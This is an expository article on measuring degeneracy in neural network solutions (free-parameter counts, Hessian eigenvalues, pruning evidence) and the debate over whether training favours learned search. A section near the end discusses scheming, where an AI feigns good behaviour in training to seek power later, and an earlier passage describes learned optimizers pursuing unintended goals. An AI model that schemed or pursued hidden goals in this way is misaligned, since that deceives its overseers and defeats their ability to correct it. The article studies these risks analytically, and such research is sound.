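# Free-parameter counts and the learning coefficient as measures of degeneracy in neural network solutions

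## Loss, parameter volume and two kinds of learned solution

In neural networks, degeneracy is the extent to which the parameters near a solution can vary with little or no rise in error. Almost every large network has some. Degeneracy matters because training may find a solution that takes up a large region of parameter space more easily than an equally accurate one that takes up a small region. One way to measure degeneracy is to count the parameters that a solution leaves free. Another is the learning coefficient, from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics. It measures how quickly the region of low-error settings shrinks as the allowed error decreases. The two measures often agree, but they can rank two solutions in opposite orders. Such disagreements bear on a long-running debate among AI safety researchers over whether training tends to produce networks that search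 for plans or networks that follow many specialised rules.

### Loss and its minima

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The largest networks have trillions of them. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) describes the usual construction, in which each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of further weights, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to every coordinate of the result. Each coordinate of an inner layer is called a hidden unit. A common nonlinear function is ReLU, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

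The loss is a score for a parameter setting, and lower is better. For a language model, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word (or piece of a word). The training loss averages this score over a finite set of examples. The population loss averages it over everything the source of the data could produce, including examples nobody has collected. Training can directly lower only the training loss, while singular learning theory is mostly about the shape of the population loss.

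Gradient descent, the standard training method, computes the slope of the training loss with respect to every parameter, changes all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. In practice it estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples, which makes the steps noisy. A local minimum is a parameter setting for which no nearby setting has a lower loss. A solution is a local minimum together with the behaviour it produces.

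Training examples alone rarely determine a single solution. Levine cites a result of Zhang and colleagues that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labelling of n points in d dimensions. For a thousand points with ten coordinates each, 2,010 parameters are enough, even if the labels are random. A network with more parameters than it needs can fit the same data in many ways, and these solutions can give different outputs for new inputs.

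The Hessian H, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, gives a first description of the loss's shape around a minimum. The slope at a minimum is zero, so for a small displacement v the loss rises by about ½vᵀHv. Each eigenvalue of H gives the curvature along one direction. A large eigenvalue means that the loss rises steeply in that direction, and a zero eigenvalue means that it is flat to second order. In the AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, the mathematician Murfet gives a simple example with ten variables and a loss equal to the sum of the squares of the first eight. Eight parameters are used, in the sense that changing any of them from its value at the minimum raises the loss, and the other two are free. The minima form a two-dimensional plane, and the Hessian has exactly two zero eigenvalues, one for each free parameter.

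A zero in the Hessian does not always mean a free parameter. The losses x² and x² + y⁴ have the same Hessian at the origin, with zero curvature in the y direction. Moving y away from zero has no effect on the first loss but raises the second, very slowly at first.

### Many settings, one behaviour

The architecture itself allows some different parameter settings to compute the same function. In a network with one hidden layer, swapping two hidden units along with their incoming and outgoing weights changes the list of parameters but not the function, because the network adds up the same contributions in a different order. With h interchangeable units there are h! orderings, which is 3,628,800 for ten units.

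The other familiar symmetry is rescaling. Multiplying a ReLU unit's input by a positive number α also multiplies its output by α. So one can multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by α and divide its outgoing weights by α without changing the network's function. For example, a zero-bias unit with incoming weight 2 and outgoing weight 3 is equivalent to one with weights 6 and 1. Each hidden unit has one such scaling factor, as *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) sets out. This symmetry does not hold for curved functions such as the sigmoid and tanh, although a tanh unit does allow a flip of sign on both sides. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have a larger version. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, show that in an attention layer one can transform the "query"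 weights by any invertible matrix and compensate for the change in the "key" weights.

Swapping units produces separate copies of a solution without changing the geometry around each one, while rescaling produces a continuous curve through the solution along which the loss stays constant. For example, a network with a single ReLU unit, incoming weight w and outgoing weight q might have the loss (wq − 1)² when both weights are positive. Its minima form the curve wq = 1, and at every point on it the Hessian has one zero eigenvalue, pointing along the curve. The other eigenvalue is 2(w² + q²), which is 4 where both weights equal 1 and about 200 where they are 10 and 0.1. The network behaves identically at both points, so raw steepness is a poor guide to what it has learned.

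Zhao and colleagues attribute much of the degeneracy of large networks to symmetry. But freedom that every parameter setting shares is little help in comparing solutions, which is roughly why Murfet calls the generic symmetries boring. Freedom specific to one solution can distinguish it from others. Levine's example is a zero column in a weight matrix. If all the weights leading out of a hidden unit are zero, nothing downstream depends on that unit, so all the weights leading into it are free. Only a solution that can do without the unit has this freedom.

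### Why volume matters to a Bayesian learner

A Bayesian learner keeps a probability distribution over all parameter settings instead of choosing one. It starts with a prior, which encodes how plausible each setting is before any data arrive. It then reweights each setting by the probability that setting gave to the observed examples, and the resulting distribution is the posterior. After n examples, a setting w has posterior density proportional to φ(w)·e^(−nLₙ(w)), where φ is the prior and Lₙ is the training loss, measured as average negative log-probability.

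A single parameter setting has no posterior weight, so the quantity of interest is usually the weight of a whole region. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, write this as the integral of φ(w)·e^(−nLₙ(w)) over the region, divided by the same integral over all of parameter space. The weight therefore depends on the region's volume as well as its loss. Suppose the prior is uniform and the loss is constant within each of two regions, A and B. If the losses are equal and A has a thousand times the volume, A gets a thousand times the weight. If A's loss is instead higher by 0.01 per example, its advantage shrinks by a factor of e^(−0.01n), so A still has more weight than B until n reaches about 690 examples.

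Real minima have sloping sides rather than flat floors and vertical walls, so as n grows, the settings that still carry weight lie closer to the bottom. The relevant quantity is then the low-loss volume, which is the volume of nearby settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than some tolerance ε. The learning coefficient describes how fast this volume shrinks as ε goes to zero.

Singular learning theory usually measures the excess loss by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true distribution of the data and the model's. This is the average extra surprise from using the model's probabilities in place of the true ones. If a coin is fair and a model gives heads a probability of ¾, the divergence is ½ln(4/3), about 0.14 per toss. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. When the loss is negative log-probability, the population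 loss equals the divergence plus a constant that does not depend on the model (ln 2 for the fair coin), so minimising one minimises the other.

Unlike a Bayesian learner, gradient descent follows one path and stops at one parameter setting. Levine lists as an open problem whether the Bayesian preference for degenerate regions also predicts where that path ends.

### A search and a collection of heuristics

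Suppose two networks have learned to solve mazes. Each receives a picture of a maze with the exit marked and returns the next step.

The first network labels the exit 0, the open squares beside it 1, the open squares beside those 2, and so on until the labels reach the traveller. It then steps to a neighbouring square with a lower label. If someone moves the exit or redraws the walls, the same procedure gives the new route.

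The second network follows many local rules instead of computing a route. For example, at a fork where one branch is visibly a dead end, it takes the other. If the exit is two squares away with no wall between, it steps towards the exit. If no other rule applies, it goes up and to the right, because most of the exits in training were there. With enough rules like these, the network solves every training maze.

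The first network has learned a general-purpose search, a procedure that accepts any problem or goal from a wide class and returns a plan for it. Here the class is modest and consists of reaching any exit in any maze. The second has learned a collection of heuristics, many specialised rules that are each useful in some situations, with no shared search procedure. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues draw the same contrast for chess in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They found that the engine Leela Chess Zero represents future optimal moves internally, and that its output depends on these representations in certain positions.

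The two networks differ internally. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) define an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. They add that a system can produce good results without being an optimizer, as a bottle cap does when it keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything. Likewise, testing the two networks on more mazes of the kind used in training might never distinguish them.

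Real networks come close to each description without fitting either exactly. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) analyses a network trained by trial and error, with no built-in planner, to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Some of the network's internal channels hold the moves it is going to make. It extends these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path runs into an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, so that another route can form. Wiping what the 59 path channels carried over from earlier steps reduced the rate of solved puzzles by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but strengthening its path-extending connections by a factor of 1.4 enabled it to solve a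 40 × 40 level. This is good evidence of a reusable planning procedure, but only for one game, and 21 of the channels had no clear interpretation.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes a less clear case. The network was trained on mazes where its goal, a piece of cheese, was always in the top-right 5 × 5 corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. A prediction based on three distances was right in 82.4% of mazes, while always guessing the cheese was right in 71.4%. Straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the network's choice even after Mini and colleagues controlled for the number of steps, which looks more like a local rule ("if the cheese is nearby, go to it") than a planned route. But the network was also partly retargetable, since changing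 one of 32,768 internal values could often send it to a chosen part of the maze.

Researchers have disagreed about what "search" means. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (Ivan Vendrov, 2022) defines it as a process that evaluates a number of candidates and returns the best, so a process is more search-like the more candidates it considers. The alignment researcher John Wentworth objected in the comments that this describes only brute force. He defines search as anything that takes in a problem from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it, by whatever means. People solving hard problems spend most of their effort on subproblems and analogies and evaluate perhaps a few dozen options, so they are a central example of search under Wentworth's definition but only a marginal one under Vendrov's.

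A maze can show how the two meanings of "search" differ. The average times a random walker takes to reach the exit from each square satisfy a system of linear equations, which a network could solve by elimination without trying any route. Always stepping to the neighbouring square with the shortest time then leads to the exit, wherever it is. This method is search under Wentworth's definition but not under Vendrov's. General-purpose search is search in Wentworth's sense, so evidence that a network evaluates few candidates is not evidence against general-purpose search.

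Mazes also favor search under either definition. Vendrov doubts that gradient descent generally selects for search, but makes an exception for randomized mazes, which have few regularities that a shortcut could use.

The distinction matters for safety because a learned search can competently pursue an unintended goal. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent, trained in mazes where every door was red, that later navigates expertly to red objects that are not doors. A collection of heuristics can also fail in new surroundings, but without a shared planner it is less likely to pursue a wrong goal along a long, unfamiliar route.

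Suppose the two idealised maze networks have exactly the same loss. If the search needs fewer parameters than the rules, it leaves more free, which gives some reason to think that training favours search. But low-loss volume also depends on how steeply the loss rises when the used parameters change, so the number of free parameters alone doesn't determine which solution is more degenerate.

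## The argument that unused parameters favour general-purpose search

The idea that training favours search because search leaves more parameters free grew out of an argument about compression. Hubinger and colleagues observed that some tasks need a very complex policy, while training methods tend to favour simple ones. Search can meet both conditions, because a network that can work out good behaviour doesn't have to store it. In their example, a list of every turn through a long maze gets longer as the maze does, but a procedure for finding a path through any maze stays short. Training that strongly favoured short descriptions might therefore produce a network that solves all mazes after seeing only one. They expected the effect to be strongest where situations differ in detail but share a structure, as in chess and Go, whereas a classifier trained on random noise would gain nothing from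 it.

This passage concerns description length and doesn't mention parameter volume. Wentworth connected the two in August 2022, arguing that the fewer parameters a policy needs, the more are free to vary, so the policy fills more of parameter space and training is more likely to find it. He also thought this was the main reason that networks with far more parameters than they need generalise at all. He concluded that he could probably rule out a collection of situation-specific computations, because a search with a simple objective is much more compact.

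The argument has four premises:

1. A general-purpose search needs fewer parameters than the collection of heuristics it replaces.
2. A solution that uses fewer parameters leaves more of them free.
3. A solution with more free parameters has a greater low-loss volume.
4. Training is more likely to find a solution with a greater low-loss volume.

If all four hold, search can be favoured even when it is only slightly more compact than a collection of heuristics. Suppose every parameter ranges from 0 to 1, a free parameter can take any value in that range, and a used parameter must stay within a window of width 0.01. A search that uses 1,000 parameters then has a volume of 0.01^1000, and a collection of heuristics that uses 1,010 has a volume of 0.01^1010. The search uses only ten fewer parameters but has 10^20 times the volume, assuming the window is equally wide for both solutions.

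Hubinger and colleagues also give an argument for search that doesn't depend on compactness. They measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining options. Training supplies P bits, and the environment has N kinds of situation, each needing a different policy. Building a search that contributes x bits in every situation uses f(x) of training's bits, and training divides the rest among the N situations. The total for each situation is (P − f(x))/N + x. If P is 1,000 and each bit of search takes 50 bits to build, then with 10 situations, pure heuristics provide 100 bits in each and pure search provides 20. With 100 situations, heuristics provide only 10 bits in each and search still provides 20. This toy model favours search in varied environments because search performs better there, whereas the volume argument is meant to choose between solutions that perform equally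 well.

### Short programs and fixed budgets

Vendrov's *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* mainly attacks the first premise. The standard measure of a program's simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the same output, and it ignores running time. One of the shortest programs for sorting a list shuffles it at random until it is in order, which could take longer than the age of the universe. Vendrov thinks people overrate search because human programmers, whose time is worth more than the computer's, do select for short programs.

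The architecture fixes the budget of computation and memory within which gradient descent must find a solution. Vendrov's example is 50 sequential steps, with 100 million multiply-and-add operations per step and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. A search uses computation that could have gone into a better direct policy. A search's shorter description makes up for this only if training rewards short descriptions, and Vendrov thought that gradient descent did so weakly, if at all.

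In the single long maze, labelling the squares by their distance from the exit takes one round for each step of the route. A program can store the rule for a round once and run it in a loop, but a network without loops needs another layer, with its own weights, for every round. If a round takes 10 weights, which the layer applies at every square, a 50-step route needs 500 weights and a 10,000-step route needs 100,000. The number of weights for search therefore grows with the maze, as the list of turns does, and the list may well be smaller. Some search methods need fewer rounds, but they do more work in each. A recurrent network, which applies the same weights in every round, needs only 10 weights for a route of any length, given enough time.

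So the first premise depends on whether a network can reuse its parameters. Hubinger and colleagues anticipated part of this. They expected a penalty on description length to favour learned optimizers and a penalty on running time to disfavour them. They conjectured that the smallest or shallowest circuit of logic gates that solves a problem is never an optimizer. They also thought that a network that could save and reuse intermediate results would be more likely to learn to search.

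### Wentworth's replies

Wentworth replied that efficient search, unlike brute force, relies on heuristics, and that a general procedure can produce them. The best-understood such procedure is problem relaxation, which means dropping some of a problem's constraints, solving the easier version and using the answer as a guide to the original. Ignoring the walls of a maze, for instance, gives the straight-line distance to the exit, which suggests exploring the squares nearest the exit first. Ignoring every constraint on a shopping trip except the calendar gives a short list of free afternoons. A network that has learned to relax problems doesn't need to store each of these heuristics separately.

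He added that heuristics tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal. For example, straight-line distance is a useful guide for most road trips, whatever the destination. A small set of heuristics can therefore serve many goals.

His other reply was about recursion. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, one can first plan a drive from Los Angeles to Sacramento, which is a problem of the same form. A procedure that accepts any start and end point, rather than one fixed destination, can call itself on the smaller problem. A general search procedure is therefore useful even when the network only ever faces one kind of final goal.

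Vendrov moved substantially towards expecting algorithms like A*, which finds a route by repeatedly extending the partial route with the lowest sum of distance covered and estimated distance left. He called general generators of heuristics a strong argument for expecting such algorithms. He thought recursion created an even stronger bias towards them, but only in recurrent architectures, which excluded the already dominant transformers. He still rejected the argument from parameter volume, and attributed generalisation to gradient descent's preference for small weights instead.

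The restriction to recurrent architectures excludes less now than it did in 2022. A single pass through a transformer still uses a fixed number of layers, but current models often generate long chains of reasoning before they answer, and each word becomes input to the next pass through the same weights. A model that generates 10,000 words of reasoning has reused its parameters at least 10,000 times. This kind of reuse makes a search compact, although part of the search then takes place in the text.

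There is little direct evidence, and neither Wentworth nor Vendrov counted the parameters of a network of either kind. *Searching for Goals* describes an experiment inspired by Wentworth's suggestion that one could find a network's search process and give it a new goal. The experiment used a small agent trained by reinforcement learning in a toy open-ended world. Changing the agent's internal representation of its goal could at least partly redirect its goal-dependent reflexes, but it had no long-range reasoning that could be redirected in the same way. This is weak evidence against a strong general tendency towards search, though a small agent in a toy world may have had little use for long plans.

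### The exchange over a single matrix

In the comments on Vendrov's post, Vladimir Nesov defended the link between simplicity and volume. Vendrov asked what the short description of GPT-3 was, given its 175 billion parameters. Nesov answered that "short" was relative and might still mean hundreds of gigabytes. He claimed that if you group together all the parameter settings that behave in roughly the same way, the groups with simpler behaviour will tend to be larger. Gradient descent starts at a random point and selects models by their behaviour, so it will tend to land in a large group.

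Vendrov's counterexample was a model whose only parameters were the entries of an N × N matrix. Different matrices compute different functions, so the shortest description of the model's behaviour is usually the matrix itself. He allowed that non-invertible matrices, which lose some information about their input, might count as simpler and each take up more volume. But a random matrix is almost certain to be invertible, so the pressure towards simplicity would be infinitesimal.

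The counterexample is correct, but Nesov had already excluded it by saying that his claim fails if behaviours are just the models themselves and the descriptions are exact. The single matrix favours simplicity even less than Vendrov allowed, because every linear function corresponds to exactly one parameter setting, so simple functions have no more settings than complex ones.

Adding a second layer changes this. If the network multiplies its input by one 2 × 2 matrix and then by another, it has eight parameters for a function that needs only four. For an invertible function, the first matrix can be any invertible matrix, which then determines the second, so the possible settings form a four-dimensional family. The function that sends every input to zero has a five-dimensional family. For example, the first matrix can be any matrix that maps the plane onto a line, which gives three dimensions,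 and the second can be any matrix that sends that line to zero, which adds two more. Here the simpler function does have more freedom, because the layers are redundant. Nesov's claim is therefore about particular architectures and can't be true of parameters in general.

Vendrov's remark about random matrices also raises a problem for the fourth premise. Even if each simple solution takes up more volume than each complex one, there may be many more complex ones. Suppose one search has a thousand times the volume of any single collection of heuristics, but a million different collections fit the training data equally well. Together the collections have a thousand times the volume of the search, so a process that picked low-loss settings at random would nearly always return heuristics. The argument has to compare the total volume of all the searches with that of all the collections, rather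 than only the most compact example of each.

### Can large models shrink tenfold?

Vendrov also objected on empirical grounds. If most of a large model's parameters were free, he argued, distillation should be able to train a network with 10 to 100 times fewer parameters to imitate it. In practice, he wrote, models shrank by only about a factor of two before their performance fell sharply, so most of the parameters must be essential.

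The interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq replied that the argument doesn't require a tenfold reduction, since a minimum with half its directions completely flat is already enormous. For a model the size of GPT-3, that would mean 87.5 billion free directions. He also doubted that p free directions always let one delete p weights, because a free direction can run across many weights at once. In *Basin broadness depends on the size and number of orthogonal features*, McDougall, Avery and Bushnaq (2022) developed the related idea that a minimum is broader when the network computes fewer and smaller independent features (quantities it derives from its input). Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* that many of a network's parameters play no part in the computation it implements.

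Since then, researchers have removed far more than half of a model's weights. Most of this work uses pruning, which sets weights to zero, starting with those that seem to matter least. Standard methods failed beyond about 50–60%. Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unseen Frontier*, attributed this to pruning one layer at a time to reproduce that layer's original output. They removed up to 90% of weights by minimising the loss of the whole network instead. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, removed up to 99% by pruning gradually while training continued. Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely*, reached 90% on models of up to 70 billion parameters.

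These networks still produce language, but they are much worse at it. The table shows Jang and colleagues' results for two models. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token (a word or piece of a word). A perplexity of 5.47 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 5.47 equally likely tokens. The last column is the share of school-level maths word problems that the model solved.

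| Weights removed | Perplexity, LLaMA-2-7B | Rise in loss per token | Maths problems solved, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.47 | – | 87.64% |
| 70% | 7.52 | 0.32 | 28.05% |
| 90% | 11.60 | 0.75 | 2.35% |
| 95% | 13.48 | 0.90 | 2.88% |
| 99% | 19.67 | 1.28 | 2.12% |

The loss rises even when 70% of the weights are pruned, so none of these results shows that 70% of the weights were free, let alone 99%. Scores on multiple-choice tests also fall. The 90%-pruned LLaMA-2-7B of Randrianantenaina and colleagues averaged 38.84% on seven tasks, compared with 60.21% for the intact model and 32.84% for a version that cruder pruning had reduced to near-gibberish.

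Retraining complicates the comparison further because it moves the surviving weights to a new solution. It tests whether a smaller network could do the job, not whether the original solution left parameters free. Without retraining, removing 90% of the weights by a standard method raised LLaMA-2-7B's perplexity to 1,514. A small network trained in the ordinary way does almost as well as a large one pruned to about the same size. Jang and colleagues cut a model of 1.3 billion parameters by 90.5% and got a perplexity of 25.23, while an intact model of 125 million parameters from the same family had 27.60.

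Halving a model is closer to Vendrov's original claim, and the damage depends on which ability is tested. *UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) compared versions of LLaMA-3.1-8B that pruning or distillation had halved. The distilled versions, and those where pruning could remove any weights, kept about 84–95% of the original's scores on tests of knowledge but only 40–61% on tests of reasoning. Where pruning had to remove two of every four neighbouring weights, a pattern that current chips can exploit, the model kept only 61–68% on knowledge and about 30% on reasoning. Another model, Qwen-2.5-7B, lost less. When one pruning method could remove any weights, LLaMA's score on the maths word problems fell from 76.80% to 19.48%, while Qwen's fell only from 86.66% to 75.82%.

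Removing whole units or other large structures harms performance sooner. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) reports that maths and coding models performed much worse once more than 15–20% of their neurons were pruned. In *Structural Pruning of Large Vision Language Models* (2026), three models that handle both images and text lost little performance at 30% pruning, but at 45% two of them kept only about 84% and 86% of their original performance.

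*UniComp* also makes a comparison that bears on the fixed-budget objection. Two of the halved models were distilled in the same way, but one had lost half its layers while the other had kept them all and been made narrower. The shallower model solved 29.95% of the maths word problems and the narrower one 51.63%. A further test of which layers to remove suggested that the loss of depth itself caused the difference. As Vendrov's picture implies, work that takes many steps seems to need many layers, at least when a model has to do much of the work within each pass.

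His factor of two has therefore held up fairly well as a limit on shrinking a model without serious damage, but it is weak evidence against the volume argument. That argument only requires search to leave more parameters free than heuristics do, and both could leave fewer than half. Deleting a weight is also a much harsher change than moving it slightly. von Rad and colleagues found that one method of rounding LLaMA's weights to four bits, which allows each only 16 levels, preserved 99.78% of its knowledge scores and 87.41% of its reasoning scores. Many weights that a model can't do without can still change slightly with little effect on the loss, which adds to its low-loss volume but not to its count of free parameters.

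### Parameter simplicity and scheming

A similar argument appears in the debate over scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training as part of a plan to gain power later. In his report *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of simplicity. "Re-writing simplicity" is how short the network's algorithm would be if written in a programming language such as Python. "Parameter simplicity" is how few parameters the network uses to encode the algorithm. He prefers the second because it doesn't depend on the choice of programming language, and because parameters are a resource that training has to allocate.

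Carlsmith estimates that parameter simplicity gives schemers only a tiny advantage. Almost any long-term goal could motivate scheming, so training could pick whichever goal takes the fewest parameters to encode, while an honest model needs a particular goal that may be complicated. If a trillion-parameter model uses 1% of its capacity to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each takes about a million parameters, or a millionth of the total. A schemer would save fewer parameters than that, since it also has to understand honesty. It can save only on specifying which of the concepts it already represents is its goal. With 2^50 concepts to choose from, a 50-bit label can pick out any of them. At one parameter per bit, the saving is at most about 50 parameters, a twenty-billionth of the model. A schemer may also need extra parameters for reasoning about when to behave and when to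 defect, which could cancel the saving.

Whether 50 parameters is a small number depends on why training would favour simplicity. The reason Carlsmith finds most compelling is that a simpler algorithm frees parameters for other uses that increase reward. By that reasoning, 50 parameters are negligible because they are a twenty-billionth of the model. On the volume account, the freed parameters stay unused and their effects multiply. If each used parameter is confined to 1% of its range, using 50 fewer increases the volume by a factor of 100^50, or 10^100. The two accounts conflict to some extent, because a network that uses every spare parameter has none left free, however compact its search is.

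The case for the first premise, that search uses fewer parameters, is strongest where a task varies widely and the network can run the same weights many times. Even there, researchers would still need to test whether using fewer parameters leaves more of them free, whether more free parameters mean more low-loss volume, and whether training tends to find the solutions with the most volume.

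## Four ways to count free parameters

The second premise of the volume argument, that a solution using fewer parameters leaves more of them free, looks true by definition, because a parameter that isn't used must be free. But people use the phrase "number of free parameters" for at least four different quantities:

- Free weights are individual parameters that can take any value, including zero, while the others stay as they are. Several weights count together only if they can all change at once.
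- Free dimensions are the dimensions of the set of minimum-loss parameters around the solution. A curve of equally good settings has one, and a surface has two.
- Zero eigenvalues of the Hessian mark the directions in which the loss is flat to second order.
- Near-zero eigenvalues are those below a threshold that the researcher chooses.

The four counts agree when the loss doesn't depend on some of the parameters. In Murfet's example, which has ten variables and a loss equal to the sum of the squares of the first eight, every count is two (for any threshold below 2). Carroll (2023) points out in *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* that removing such parameters gives a smaller model that behaves identically. Most of the freedom in a real network does not come from parameters that can be removed this simply.

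### Two weights and one free direction

Suppose a network with two weights, a and b, computes f(x) = abx, and the correct output is x. If the inputs have an average square of 1, the mean squared error loss is (ab − 1)². One solution is a = b = 1. Raising only a to 1.1 increases the loss from 0 to 0.01, and deleting a increases it to 1. The same is true of b, so the network has no free weights.

But a and b can change together. The loss has the same form as the loss for the single ReLU unit described earlier, so its minima form the curve ab = 1, and the solution has one free dimension and one zero eigenvalue.

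The table gives three of the counts for this loss and three others. It omits near-zero eigenvalues because their number depends on the threshold.

| Loss | Solution | Free weights | Free dimensions | Zero eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁² + … + x₈², ten variables | all zero | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (ab − 1)² | a = b = 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x² + y⁴ | x = y = 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (ab)² | a = b = 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

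The second row shows why Bushnaq doubted that p free directions always let one delete p weights. Neither weight is zero anywhere on the curve ab = 1, so moving along it never lets one delete a weight.

Some free directions allow weights to be deleted, but only if other weights change at the same time. Suppose one hidden unit's output always equals the sum of two others. A unit in the next layer receives the same total input if its weight from the first unit falls by t and its weights from the other two rise by t. Setting t to the first weight's original value makes that weight zero. Bushnaq and colleagues show that each such linear dependence creates one free direction for every unit in the next layer. If that layer has 100 units, one could delete 100 weights. A pruning method that only sets weights to zero, without adjusting the rest, would find none of them.

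The second premise is therefore less secure than it looks. Consider a larger network that computes f(x) = (ab + cd)x, again with x as the correct output. One solution has a = b = 1 and c = d = 0. Another has all four weights equal to about 0.71. The first uses two parameters, in the sense that changing a or b raises the loss while changing c or d alone does not. The second uses all four. Near either solution, a small change raises the loss only if it changes the sum ab + cd, so both have three free dimensions. The first solution uses half as many parameters and gains a free weight as a result, but it has no more free dimensions than the second.

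If we define the number of parameters a solution uses as the total minus its free dimensions, the premise is true by definition. The argument then depends on showing that the first premise, that search uses fewer parameters than heuristics, holds under this definition. Showing that a search has a shorter description or fewer nonzero weights would no longer be enough.

### Coordinates and thresholds

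The number of free weights depends on the coordinates used to describe the network. For positive weights, one can describe the network abx by u = ab and v = ln a instead of by a and b. The network behaves the same, but the loss becomes (u − 1)², which doesn't involve v, so v is a free weight. The number of free dimensions is more robust, because a smooth, reversible change of coordinates can bend the minimum-loss set but can't change its dimension. It also can't change the number of the Hessian's zero eigenvalues at a minimum of the loss.

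A change of coordinates can change the size of the nonzero eigenvalues, and therefore the number below a threshold. Even in the original coordinates, the count can differ between two parameter settings that compute the same function. For abx, the nonzero eigenvalue is 4 at (a, b) = (1, 1) but about 200 at (10, 0.1). A threshold of 100 therefore gives two near-zero eigenvalues at the first setting and one at the second.

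Counting zero eigenvalues has a different weakness, because they are often exactly zero only at a minimum, and training rarely stops exactly there. In the abx network, the zero eigenvalue becomes 0.38 at a = b = 0.9, slightly short of the minimum, and −0.42 at a = b = 1.1. Bushnaq and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing the loss with the squared difference between the altered network's outputs and the original network's outputs. The original network is always at a minimum of that function.

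A more serious weakness is that small changes to the architecture can turn zero eigenvalues into small positive ones. Kühn and Rosenow (2026) measured this effect in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*. They began with a two-layer linear network with h inputs, h hidden units and c outputs, which has h² + hc weights. Inserting any invertible h × h matrix and its inverse between the layers leaves the function unchanged, so h² eigenvalues are zero and the remaining hc are positive. The abx network is the case h = c = 1.

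Kühn and Rosenow then made the hidden units gradually less linear. Each unit multiplied its negative inputs by 1 − s, so s = 0 gave the linear network and s = 1 gave ordinary ReLU. In their example, with 20 inputs, 20 hidden units and three outputs, the linear network has 460 weights and 400 zero eigenvalues. For any positive s, only 20 of these eigenvalues stay at zero, one for the rescaling of each hidden unit. The others grow roughly in proportion to s², so at s = 0.1 they are about a hundredth of their size in the ReLU network. Even at s = 1, a gap separates the 63 large eigenvalues from the 397 smaller ones. The number of zero eigenvalues therefore falls from 400 in the linear network to 20 in the ReLU network, while the number below a threshold placed in the gap falls only from 400 to 397.

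A network with 410,880 weights, trained to sort small photographs into ten classes, showed a similar pattern. It had about 900 strongly curved directions, leaving 409,980, or 99.8%, with little curvature. Rescaling accounts for only 256 exactly free directions, one for each hidden unit, so almost all the apparent freedom is approximate. The 99.8% figure doesn't mean that one could delete that share of the weights, because most of these directions involve many weights at once.

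Counting near-zero eigenvalues seems the most useful approach for trained networks, but the choice of threshold needs a justification. Low-loss volume suggests a way to choose it. In a direction with curvature h, a displacement v raises the loss by ½hv², so the loss reaches the tolerance ε at v = √(2ε/h). If the parameters can only move by a distance R, a direction is effectively free when h is below 2ε/R². With R = 1 and ε = 0.01, the threshold is 0.02. Making the tolerance a hundred times smaller lowers the threshold by the same factor, so fewer directions count as free.

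Choosing a threshold then means choosing a tolerance, which Bushnaq and colleagues describe as an open problem. They suggest choosing the tolerance to suit the question being studied. For comparing several networks trained on the same task from different random starts, a natural tolerance is the variation in loss between them.

*Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* argues that the choice of counting method matters a great deal. Its example is a network with 256 parameters that learns to output zero for every input. The exact geometry of the minimum would determine how this network learns only if it had an astronomically large number of training examples. With any realistic number, the network has far fewer effective degrees of freedom than the exact geometry implies, because moving the parameters in many directions raises the loss too little to matter.

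### The effect of the data

The number of free directions also depends on which examples the loss is averaged over. In *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, Cooper (2018) considers a network with N parameters that fits k training examples perfectly, where N is greater than k. Each example requires the network's output to equal a particular number, and this equation normally removes one dimension from the set of solutions. Cooper proves that, possibly after an arbitrarily small change to the data, the set of perfect solutions has exactly N − k dimensions. If the equations are independent, the Hessian at each solution has N − k zero eigenvalues. The proof assumes a smooth activation function, so it doesn't cover ReLU itself.

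By this result, a network with a million parameters that perfectly fits 10,000 examples normally has 990,000 free dimensions, whether it fits them with a search or with a collection of heuristics. If the volume argument counts free dimensions of the training loss, it therefore gives no reason to favour either solution.

Some solutions have more than N − k free dimensions, and they may be the most interesting ones. Hebbar (2022) explains in *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* that each example removes at most one dimension, and removes none if the other examples already impose the same constraint. A solution can therefore have more than N − k free dimensions only if the gradients of the network's output with respect to the parameters are linearly dependent across examples. Hebbar argues that this usually happens because the network discards information. If two inputs produce identical activations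 in some layer, the output responds to the later weights in the same way for both.

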